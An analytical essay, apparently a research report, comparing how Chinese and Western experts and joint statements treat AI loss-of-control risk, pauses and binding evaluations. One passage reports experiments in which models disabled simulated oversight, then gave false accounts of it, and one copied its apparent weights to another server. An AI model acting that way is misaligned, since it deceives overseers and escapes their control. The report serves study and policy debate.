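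The summary would still have needed to change between the two editions even if experts were just as alarmed as before, because the newer edition describes a different event. It drops the time limit of "the next several years", which makes the event more probable by allowing more years for it to happen. It also concentrates on severe cases, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and that makes the event less probable.

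The International AI Safety Report's explanation of why experts disagree changed between the 2025 and 2026 editions. In 2025, the likelihood of losing control depended mainly on whether future systems will have the capabilities to undermine human control and whether they will use them. The 2026 edition added a third factor, the environment in which people deploy the systems, including how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, what resources a system can reach and what it has permission to do.

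Loss of control requires all three conditions, so its probability is the probability that systems gain the capabilities, times the probability that they are then inclined to use them against people's wishes, times the probability that people then give them the opportunity. Experts who disagree about each factor can therefore reach very different estimates. For example, using invented numbers, an expert who puts the factors at 90%, 70% and 80% arrives at about 50%, while one who puts them at 30%, 20% and 20% arrives at about 1%. If new experiments persuaded both that the middle factor was 50%, their estimates would still be 36% and 3%. Settling one factor would help but probably not end the disagreement.

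The evidence also changed between the 2025 and 2026 reports. The 2025 report recorded agreement that existing systems could not create "any meaningful risk" of actively escaping control, and described the relevant capabilities as rudimentary. The 2026 report, which used evidence published before December 2025, still judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities. But it cited laboratory experiments in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what had been presented to it as its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to a new server.

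### The range of progress expected by 2030

In 2025 the International AI Safety Report said that capabilities could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly", and that each possibility was compatible with the evidence and with expert opinion. Researchers disagreed partly about *scaling*, which means training models with ever more computing power and data. Some expected it to remove the remaining weaknesses, while others argued that the systems partly rely on memorised patterns and need new ideas.

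The International AI Safety Report connected this dispute over the pace of AI progress to loss of control. Its writers thought AI systems were unlikely to gain the necessary capabilities within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case they could not rule it out. A reader who wants to know why two experts disagree about loss of control can therefore start by asking how fast each expects AI to improve.

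"Slowly" and "rapidly" are loose words, and the 2026 edition replaces them with four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries:

- Progress stalls. Systems quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but they remain unreliable and depend on detailed human guidance.
- Progress slows. Systems work as useful assistants that can use a computer and correct some of their own errors.
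- Progress continues. Systems complete many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates. Systems match or surpass people at intellectual work and pursue broad goals on their own.

The International AI Safety Report calls all four scenarios for AI progress by 2030 plausible and notes "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. The range is wider than before because its lower end is now no progress instead of slow progress. The experts came no closer to agreement, but the text became more precise, since in 2030 anyone will be able to check roughly which scenario fits.

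### Evaluations, and the missing question of a pause

The International AI Safety Report presents a mostly united view on evaluations. Both editions use the term "evaluation gap". In 2025 it meant that testing methods were immature and that a model could pass every current test and still be unsafe. The 2025 edition also cited researchers who argued that tests might never assure the safety of advanced agents (systems that plan and act by themselves) if those agents could tell a test from real use. By 2026 it had become more common for models to make this distinction, and that year's edition concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder.

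Both sides of the argument about binding evaluations can use this finding. Opponents will ask why a company should shelve a model because of an unreliable test, and supporters will answer that unreliable tests are a reason to make the company prove its model is safe. The International AI Safety Report does not take a side. Its 2025 edition listed the choice of "sensible risk thresholds to trigger mitigations" among the questions on which researchers broadly agree that progress would help, and described how nuclear regulators set numerical limits on acceptable risk. According to the 2026 edition, it remains difficult to say when a model is likely enough to undermine control "to warrant mandatory mitigation".

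Pausing gets even less attention. The 2025 executive summary declines to discuss how regulation might affect the speed of AI development, and the 2026 executive summary does not mention a pause either. The nearest passages are in the 2026 edition's sections on jobs and governance. The jobs section mentions proposals for "pacing AI deployment" so that workers can adapt, and the governance section notes that countries may hesitate over safety measures that slow development if they think others are not taking them.

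The rule against recommending policies does not fully explain why the International AI Safety Report leaves out expert disagreement about a pause. The report could have recorded that disagreement without taking a side, as it did with economists' disagreement about jobs. Perhaps its writers found little research to summarise. A scientific survey is also better suited to questions of fact, such as the probability of losing control of AI, than to questions of what to do, such as whether to pause.

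A survey can also avoid a dispute by narrowing its scope. The 2026 edition omits bias, copyright, environmental damage and privacy, all of which the 2025 edition covered. Privacy is the one major category on which Siddiqui and colleagues found less than moderate overlap between American and Chinese documents. The writers say they narrowed the scope to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and to complement a UN panel with a broader remit, and there is no sign that they dropped privacy to avoid a dispute.

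| Edition | How likely loss of control is | Whether to pause or slow development | Which evaluations should bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Records the disagreement | Silent, in the key findings | General heading only |
| 2026 | Records the disagreement | Silent, in the executive summary | General heading only |

### Why recorded disagreement is not vagueness

Under the signing test, the report at first seems as vague as a statement that AI may pose serious risks. Someone who puts the probability of losing control of AI at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both accept that statement, and both could also accept that expert opinion "varies greatly".

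But the sentence about expert opinion could easily have been false. If every expert had given a figure between 1% and 2%, it would be wrong, while the sentence about serious risks would still be true. A reader who trusts the report therefore learns that the question is open. The geneticists in Beatty's study hid their disagreement, so a minister who read their report could not have known that the question was open.

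A minister who knows the question is open can better predict which measures will be controversial than one who has only a general heading. By the earlier calculation, a measure that removes a tenth of the risk is worth its cost when *p* is greater than 10 × *C* / *L*. If the measure costs 0.01% of the possible loss, it is worthwhile for anyone who puts *p* above 0.1%, so the minister can expect support from almost everyone except those who think loss of control is practically impossible. If it costs 0.5%, the threshold is 5%, and the minister should expect experts to disagree.

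The writers also give reasons, so readers can judge the dispute for themselves. One argument for concern comes from mathematical models in which most goals that a capable system might acquire would lead it to evade human control, because an overseer could interfere with almost any goal. Bengio presents this argument and points out its weakness, which is that some of the key models assume, wrongly and for simplicity, that a system is equally likely to draw any of the possible lessons from its training.

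A fair objection to this practice is that it does not show how many experts hold each view. "Some" and "others" could mean an even split or a nine-to-one split, and giving each side a sentence can make a fringe view look like a major one. The 2026 report cites six sources for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and four for the view that such catastrophes are implausible, but the number of publications does not measure how expert opinion divides. The phrase "varies greatly" is the writers' own judgement, and they present no survey of experts to support it.

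### Who disagrees with whom

A more serious gap, for the question of whether Chinese and Western scientists agree, is that the International AI Safety Report does not show how disagreements divide by country. Suppose there are 50 Chinese and 50 Western experts, and 30 of the 100 consider loss of control implausible. If all 30 are Chinese, the two governments are receiving opposite advice. If 15 come from each group, each government has the same argument at home. The report's sentence would be identical in both cases. Readers could follow the numbered references to named authors and look up where they work, but the experts who have published on the question may not be typical of their countries. Evidence on where the split runs therefore has to come from what Chinese and Western experts say separately.

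The report could have given this information, because it did something similar for another question. The 2026 edition cites a pilot study that asked how likely it is that AI will soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Experts in forecasting AI gave a median of 20%, and *superforecasters*, generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. These figures show the size of the disagreement and who is on each side. A future edition could put the question about loss of control to its own panel and advisers and publish the answers by country, without names. Nominees might refuse to answer, but that would also be informative.

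### Reservations, and the government that left

No nominee, from China or elsewhere, attached a reservation to the opening pages of either edition, where the contributors and the rules appear. This means little, since a panel member who only gives feedback has nothing to dissent from. China's nomination shows that its government was willing to take part, but not that its nominee agreed with any particular sentence. The contributors to the 2025 edition said they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The 2026 wording is milder, stating only that the contributors "differ on some points".

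The United States was the only country to leave the panel for the 2026 edition, reducing the number of countries represented from 30 to 29. Bengio confirmed when the edition came out that Washington had declined to back it. American scientists and companies stayed involved, however. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton were in the writing group, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the reviewers.

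Some evidence suggests that joint texts are not thin simply because China will not accept more. According to the *Times*, the United States wanted existential risk kept out of the Paris summit statement. The 2026 edition of the report, which had a Chinese nominee on its panel and no American one, still includes the view of some experts that losing control of AI could lead to human extinction.

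## Statements that ask for a ban or a binding limit

Contributors to the International AI Safety Report could describe the debate about loss of control without taking a position. Since 2023, three public campaigns have collected signatures for short statements that do take one, and scientists from China and the West have signed all three. If the critics are right that the two groups agree only by being vague, we should find either that few Chinese scientists signed or that the statements are vaguer than they look.

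### One sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety published the first text on 30 May 2023. Its signers hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The text has 22 words. According to a news report republished on techyes, the organisers kept it short to avoid disagreement among the signers.

Hundreds of academics and business leaders had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* by the day of its launch (Los Angeles Times, 2023). The first fifty names include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Four of the fifty worked at Chinese institutions: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. The fifty do not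 include Andrew Yao, the Tsinghua public policy scholar Xue Lan, or the head of any Chinese company that trains large models. The most obvious absences on the American side were Meta and LeCun, as The Decoder noted.

LeCun could not have signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, because he thought the danger was imaginary. Almost anyone else could have, whatever probability they put on losing control of AI, including someone who expects machines to stay obedient but fears that terrorists will use them to design a virus. The phrase "global priority" is just as broad. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted as much effort as the world has put into preventing nuclear war, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. A signer who wanted only a larger research budget would still have had no reason to object to the phrase.

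The organisers claimed to have settled no more than this. They wanted to open up discussion and create *common knowledge*, which means that people who take the danger seriously know how many others do, and know that the others know it too. The sentence served that purpose well, but it is a poor counterexample to the critics because it does not change anyone's position on the three contested questions.

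### Red lines by the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025 urges governments "to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026. It calls for the lines to be operational and backed by robust enforcement. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. About 200 experts and public figures signed at first, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. By July 2026, more than 300 had signed, along with over 90 organisations.

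The four best-known Chinese names, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng and Xue, are all on this list. The organisations that signed include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which trains models, and Z.ai, formerly known in English as Zhipu AI. No large American developer signed as a company, but some of their senior people signed as individuals, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, who runs information security at Anthropic. The signatories the campaign displays include no chief executive of a big developer from either country.

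People who disagree about AI risk could accept some parts of the text. The signers write that many experts warn of growing difficulty in keeping control of AI "in the coming years". That is true even if the experts are wrong, so a sceptic could accept it. But someone who thinks that companies should set their own limits, or that only national governments should set them, cannot sincerely sign the demand for an enforced international agreement.

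The organisers leave scientists and diplomats to define what the agreement should forbid, and write that their campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines". Their examples cover self-replicating systems, social scoring, autonomous weapons and the safety of children, but they caution that not every signer may share the views in their explanatory notes. A signer who cares only about keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, which the American and Chinese presidents had already agreed to do in 2024, has signed the same text as one who wants to outlaw mass surveillance. The organisers describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", which is close to what the critics say, although the organisers mean it as a reason for hope.

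The wording of one of the examples also changed between statements. The Beijing red line on self-replication allowed copying only with both human approval and human assistance. The campaign's version, which it credits to leading Chinese and American scientists, requires only explicit authorisation. A model that copies itself unaided on a researcher's instruction arguably crosses the first line but not the second.

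A deadline at least lets anyone check the result. The organisers sketched a route in which governments would endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and a UN dialogue in Geneva would list clear and verifiable ones in July. By December, the UN General Assembly could invite negotiations, or a group of willing states could open them. Under this plan, negotiations would only be starting at the end of the year, but the text that people signed calls for a working agreement with enforcement by then.

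Progress has been slower than planned. Before the Geneva meeting, the campaign reported contacts with diplomats from over twenty countries and six workshops in five countries. Participants at every workshop identified the same six areas of concern, including loss of control. One workshop took place in Delhi during the summit, but the campaign's account mentions no endorsement of red lines by the governments there. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement with China to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. A consultant quoted in Fortune (2026) saw it as China's answer to an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, so it may give one group of countries a place to negotiate without bringing China and the United States any closer. By mid-October 2026, eleven weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement that the signers wanted,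 and a treaty with enforcement by December looked very unlikely.

### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the project.

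The first reports put the number of prominent signatories at more than 700 (RTHK, *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race*, 2025) and more than 800 (Engadget, *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*). The public could sign too, and almost 65,000 people had done so within days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* had 71,390 signatures in late July 2026, including 5,000 from a separate petition, so nearly all the signatures came during the first burst of publicity.

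Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang both signed this statement, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The institute also names Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai. It is less clear whether Zeng and Xue signed. MIRI, an American research institute that favours halting the race to superintelligence, compiled Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The collection includes Zeng's signatures on the 2023 pause letter and the extinction statement but not on this one. It also omits his signature on the red lines call, so its omission here is weak evidence that he didn't sign.

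| | Extinction, 2023 | Red lines, 2025 | Superintelligence, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Not among the first fifty names | Signed | Signed |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Yi Zeng | Signed | Signed | Unconfirmed |
| Xue Lan | Not among the first fifty names | Signed | Unconfirmed |
| Zhang Peng (Z.ai) | Not among the first fifty names | His company signed | Signed |
| Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Signed | Not among the names displayed | Did not sign |

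All four conveners of the IDAIS meetings (Bengio, Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang) signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Someone who opposes every pause cannot sign such a call, so the critics' charge of vagueness fails on one of the contested questions. Yet none of the statements from the IDAIS meetings mentions a general pause or a ban on superintelligence. On this point the four agreed on more as individuals than in their joint statements, whereas Beatty's account of masked disagreement would lead us to expect the opposite.

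It is unclear how much the signers agreed on, because the details are vague. In the paragraph that introduces the statement, superintelligence means AI that can outperform all humans "on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), it means AI that outperforms them "at most cognitive tasks". A system that beat every human at 60 tasks out of 100 would be forbidden under the second definition and allowed under the first. The signers also don't specify when development begins. Nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce superintelligence, so a ban that starts only when a system qualifies would come too late, and one that starts earlier needs some other limit, such as a limit on computing power.

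The condition about scientists leaves open which scientists count, what share of them must agree, and who would ask them and how. If one signer expects researchers to solve the problem in two years and another expects that they never will, the first has signed up to a short delay and the second to a permanent ban. Lifting the ban would also depend on the same kind of agreement that critics distrust, since someone could present a sufficiently vague joint document about safety as the required consensus.

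Polls of public support are easy to misread, as the institute's own American survey shows. In it, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed, based on the second figure, that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". But that 95% includes people who want more regulation or have no opinion, and they do not necessarily oppose the race. The institute also polled only Americans, and the signers do not say whether Chinese or European opinion would have to change before anyone lifted the ban.

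The statement's supporters describe it differently. Tegmark said that experts want to ban superintelligence. Russell wrote in the same press release that the proposal "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures like those other dangerous technologies already face. The wording fits both descriptions because the prohibition would end once safety is shown, so whether it amounts to a licensing rule or a ban depends on how soon you expect that to happen.

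### Whether a personal signature is cheap

None of these signers can carry out a ban, so *q*, the chance that signing helps bring one about, is close to zero. By the same reasoning as for the Beijing statement, even a small gain in reputation, *b*, is then enough reason to sign.

That reckoning leaves out the embarrassment of being caught acting against one's own signature. Call it *k*, and the condition for signing becomes

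*b* − *k* + *q* × (*p* × *r* × *L* − *C*) > 0.

*k* is close to zero for a professor who trains no large models, but it is large for the head of a company that openly aims to build superintelligence, because journalists, employees and regulators would bring up the signature at every product launch.

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who lead three American AI companies, all signed the extinction statement, which requires nothing of them. Two and a half years later, nobody in the leadership of those companies had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). Six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had. If signing had no consequences, the executives would presumably have signed both. Not signing the second is weak evidence of how likely they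 think disaster is, since they had already called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. The fifteen employees' signatures are better evidence of what the signers believe, because they publicly opposed a goal that their industry's leaders had set.

On the Chinese side, the institute found no signers at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud and only one at Z.ai, its chief executive, Zhang Peng. His signature looks like the strongest evidence against the argument that signing took little sacrifice, since his company competes to build ever more capable models. But his *k* was much smaller than Altman's would have been, though that doesn't make him insincere. Three weeks before the launch, he told reporters that superintelligence was too vague a concept to predict a date for, and that by 2030 AI would probably surpass people only in some respects (Business Day, 2025). If he still thought so in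 October, the prohibition covered nothing that he expected his company to build soon. A ban at the frontier also hurts a company less if it is behind its rivals.

Chinese academics run a different risk, that of getting ahead of their government. Xue is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and the Carnegie Endowment describes both him and Yao as actively shaping Chinese AI policy. They could lose influence by backing a foreign campaign that officials dislike. The red lines call was fairly safe for them, since Beijing had been asking for global rules on AI since 2023. Yao took a bigger risk by signing the call for a prohibition, because official policy supports AI development as well as safety.

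A signature can also be useful when the signer has no power over the outcome. Suppose ten scientists would each speak up in favour of a slowdown, but only if they knew that at least five others would. All ten may stay silent because each believes the rest disagree. A public list of six names would end the silence, even if signing was easy. The organisers of both the extinction and the superintelligence statements said they wanted to create this kind of common knowledge. Easy signatures become a problem if some signers did not mean them, so it matters what signers say in their own words.

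### What the signers said in Chinese

Zeng gave the fullest explanation for signing, though he was discussing the 2023 pause letter. Shen (2023) interviewed him for *Wenhui Bao*, a Shanghai newspaper, about six weeks after the letter came out. Zeng said the pause was necessary because companies were rushing to build large models while few talked about preventing the risks. He called the six-month length only a proposal, worth trying but not long enough.

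Zeng's later comments on superintelligence are gentler. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, printed a conversation between him and one of its commentators, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"; Peng and Zeng, 2026). The commentator described the October statement as a call to *zanhuan* (put off for the time being) the development of superintelligence. An English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), uses the phrase temporary "prohibition", with quotation marks around the second word. Zeng did not correct the description or mention whether he had signed the statement. He said it would be better to slow the pace slightly and make the foundations of safety solid. Much of his advice was about how to build superintelligence well, by giving it its own moral intuition and empathy. He also said that developed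 countries with advanced technology have a special duty of restraint.

So the *People's Daily* presented the prohibition to its readers as a postponement. Russell's gloss also softened the ban, so the change is not unique to China, though he kept the demand for proof of safety, while the Chinese version mostly kept the delay. The newspaper may also have chosen the milder word and Zeng let it stand. He was blunter in April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders. MIRI quotes him as saying that there was neither scientific evidence nor "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to rule out catastrophe. In effect, he was saying that the first condition for lifting the ban had not been met.

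There is no sign that Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang or Zhang Peng withdrew their names. Yao warned in June 2025, months before he signed, that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. In April 2026 he and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the IDAIS statement from London. It does not repeat the call for a prohibition, but that meeting was about misuse, so the omission is weak evidence that they changed their minds.

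### Grades

| Statement | How likely loss of control is | Whether to pause or slow development | Which evaluations should bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 2023 | General heading only | Silent | Silent |
| Red lines, 2025 | General heading only | Silent on a general pause; on systems that cross a line, a position without a measurable trigger | Position without a measurable trigger |
| Superintelligence, 2025 | General heading only | Position without a measurable trigger, for superintelligence only | Silent |

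The deadline in the red lines call does not earn the top grade because it sets a date for governments, not a level of risk at which a developer must act. The superintelligence statement gets the low grade in the last cell because its signers, although they want proof of safety before anyone goes ahead, left the decision to scientific opinion and public support. A person who distrusts every existing test could therefore sign it as easily as one who wants tests to decide.

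## What experts in China and the West say separately

Yi Zeng's interviews show what one signer thought. To judge whether the joint documents hide a gap between China and the West, we first need to know whether there is one. Critics sometimes compare Chinese experts with Western ones but rarely compare Western experts with each other, which matters as much. If Western experts disagree widely, a joint text on AI risk would have to be vague even if no Chinese scientist had taken part.

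### Loss of control: what researchers answer in surveys

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For its fourth round, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people invited by mistake, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Chinese institutions produce a large share of the papers at these venues, so the sample almost certainly includes many Chinese researchers.

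AI Impacts asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. One wording asked specifically about people's inability to control advanced AI systems. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, between 41.2% and 51.4% put the probability above 10%, depending on the wording.

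Portfolio gives no breakdown by country, but its totals show that researchers outside China disagree with each other. If a fifth of the respondents worked in China (an invented figure), the others would be deeply split however those in China answered. If no respondent in China had given a probability of 10% or more, 64% of the others would have. If all of them had, 39% of the others would have.

These figures have weaknesses. Nine in ten of those invited did not reply. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. AI Impacts published the answers in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting them, so they predate that year's incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

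### Loss of control: what named experts say

Some Western researchers give much higher figures. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on keeping Anthropic's systems in line with human values, agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50% without giving a period. It also says that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

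These people can't be reliably ranked from least to most worried. Williams's figure assumes that nobody acts, so someone who expects governments to act could accept it and still think extinction unlikely. Irving's figure may cover a century or more. Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on the control of AI systems, avoided numbers. He now thinks there is a "meaningful risk" that people will soon lose control of AI for good, with disastrous results, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. All five work on AI safety or have worked at the same few companies, and their views are far from that of Yann LeCun, who finds the whole idea ridiculous.

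Chinese scientists who warn about the same danger mostly do so without percentages. In the interview that China Daily printed in English, Zeng distinguished general AI, which he treats as a tool for processing information, from superintelligence, which he expects to be more like a living thing. He said people would probably not understand many of its thoughts and actions, which would make it harder to control. He asked what would happen if it turned out to be "super-malevolent", and said that this uncertainty was the cause for concern. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao, who studies international security at Tsinghua University, names losing control over AI agents as a risk that China and the United States share, along with AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks. Neither man says how large the risk is, so someone who puts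 it at 1% could agree with both.

Such statements therefore don't show whether Chinese scientists give lower odds than Western ones. In CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, says Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. His organisation exists partly to promote such agreement, so his view needs checking against other evidence.

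The AI Impacts survey gives some support to the first half of his claim and casts doubt on the second. In the survey, 83% of researchers considered it a matter of substantial or extreme concern that AI makes false information easier to spread, 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Worrying more about harmful content than about runaway machines therefore does not seem peculiar to China, though people often treat it that way. Portfolio also mentions a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, of whom 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A censor's worry about "wrong" opinions is not the same as a researcher's worry about deepfakes, but the order of priorities is similar.

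A researcher's training may affect their views on AI risk more than their nationality does. Field found that the experts who knew least about the basic concepts of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn them. If learning the arguments causes the worry, we would expect any gap between Chinese and Western researchers to shrink as the arguments spread in Chinese. Logogram has the impression that the Chinese figures it discusses have not had to defend their views in the kind of combative online debate that Western safety researchers are used to, which would help explain why they rarely give numbers.

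### What each side makes compulsory

China already has binding evaluations in the strict sense. Developers must register most new public-facing models with the government, and the models must pass a series of tests before release, according to *China is scared of AI* (2026) by Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution. Chan says the rules generally target political and social harm, such as deepfakes of leaders, unwelcome statements about Taiwan, and chatbots that make people dependent on them.

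A developer could fail the Chinese tests because its model discusses Tiananmen Square, while a model that could copy itself to another server might pass. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the 2024 safety benchmark from the state-linked China Academy of Information and Communications Technology put hazardous chemicals under content security, in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. The benchmark tested whether a model produces forbidden text, whereas American evaluators test whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than a search engine would. Siddiqui and colleagues saw the two approaches converging, but unevenly. A Chinese committee added the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons to a draft safety standard in 2024, then removed it from a later draft.

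The rules also apply mainly to products the public can use. A developer that runs a powerful model only in its own laboratory does not need to register it as a public service, though loss of control could begin there. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment sees Beijing moving this year from regulating what AI says to regulating what it does, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

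The West has no single rule comparable to this. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it does not set a test result above which a model must stay off the market. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump rescinded it, and said in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart president". California requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks, but the companies decide for themselves what a bad result means.

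The American company Anthropic wants independent monitors inside AI companies. CNA notes that China has not proposed this and relies on developers' obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Siddiqui and colleagues found a similar difference in 2024. American documents described outside auditors as desirable, while Chinese ones described them as an option for companies that could not do the work themselves.

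In September 2026 Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-linked think tank in Beijing, proposed replacing an abstract red line with levels of risk and response that can change over time. He also called for shared terms for when training should slow or stop. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, by contrast, signed the Beijing red lines, so Chinese experts disagree about the form limits should take.

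Liu's levels would let officials respond to a finding like the Fudan report on self-replication with closer monitoring, without first deciding whether a model had crossed a line. But a government or company can move a level when it becomes inconvenient. American companies face the same temptation with their responsible scaling policies, which also tie safety measures to levels of capability.

The proposal takes a position on pausing but sets no measurable trigger, and it would reach the top grade if the two sides specified the numbers. It is firmer on pausing than any IDAIS statement because no one who opposes every halt in training could accept it, although the IDAIS statements do demand that developers stop individual systems.

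### What the policy documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents written for domestic readers, so their findings do not depend on who signed a joint statement. They rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak. It was strong on four topics that cause little controversy: users' lack of information about AI systems, unreliable systems, the use of AI to improve safety, and consultation among the people affected.

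The two sides' documents overlapped moderately on dangerous capabilities and evaluations. Among the dangerous capabilities, they were close on chemical and biological weapons, but American writers discussed self-replication and the evasion of human control much more often. The overlap was weak on liability, risk assessments, and *input controls*, which restrict access to the data or computing power that developers need. The weak overlap on input controls matters for a pause because any joint slowdown that governments could verify would probably involve limits on computing power.

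The overlap supports the defenders of joint documents. Diplomatic politeness cannot explain it, since neither side was writing for the other. But the overlap is strongest where agreeing means giving up the least, as the critics would predict.

The study is also less independent than it looks. Its first author, Saad Siddiqui, works at the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS meetings, and its purpose was to find topics on which the two countries could cooperate. Two of the researchers graded the overlap separately and settled their differences by discussion, but did not formally measure how often they had agreed. The study is also out of date on American policy. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American quotations came from the executive branch, many from the order that Trump has since rescinded.

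### The quarrel over slowing down in 2026

Employees of AI companies raised the question of slowing down in a letter in July 2026, and the argument intensified in September. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slower pace at the frontier of AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Amodei wrote that a global slowdown "will require cooperation with China", but he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on advanced chip sales. The News International reports that he wanted to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible".

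Beijing's response came in three days:

- On Sunday the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the plan a "Cold War playbook" for AI.
- On Monday the foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". A *China Daily* editorial called the support of the three American executives a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. On the same day the authorities released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of recommendations on AI risks and safeguards.
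- On Tuesday a ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that all countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

Framework 3.0 covers autonomous agents, cyber threats from the most advanced models, and *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Its release was probably unrelated to Amodei, since the previous version came out in September 2025. But China's authorities published guidance on one of his main worries on the same day that its foreign ministry rejected his approach. The researcher Gabriel Wagner concludes that the two have more in common "than people might assume". However, the framework only makes recommendations, and these reports don't mention any recommendation to slow down.

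Chinese writers had a reasonable complaint about the terms. A Chinese scientist who wanted every lab in the world to slow down could still refuse a plan that keeps his country behind. Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026) accuses American firms of using talk of risk to keep competitors out and justify chip controls. That accusation is convenient for Beijing, but the essay's support for chip controls made it easy to believe.

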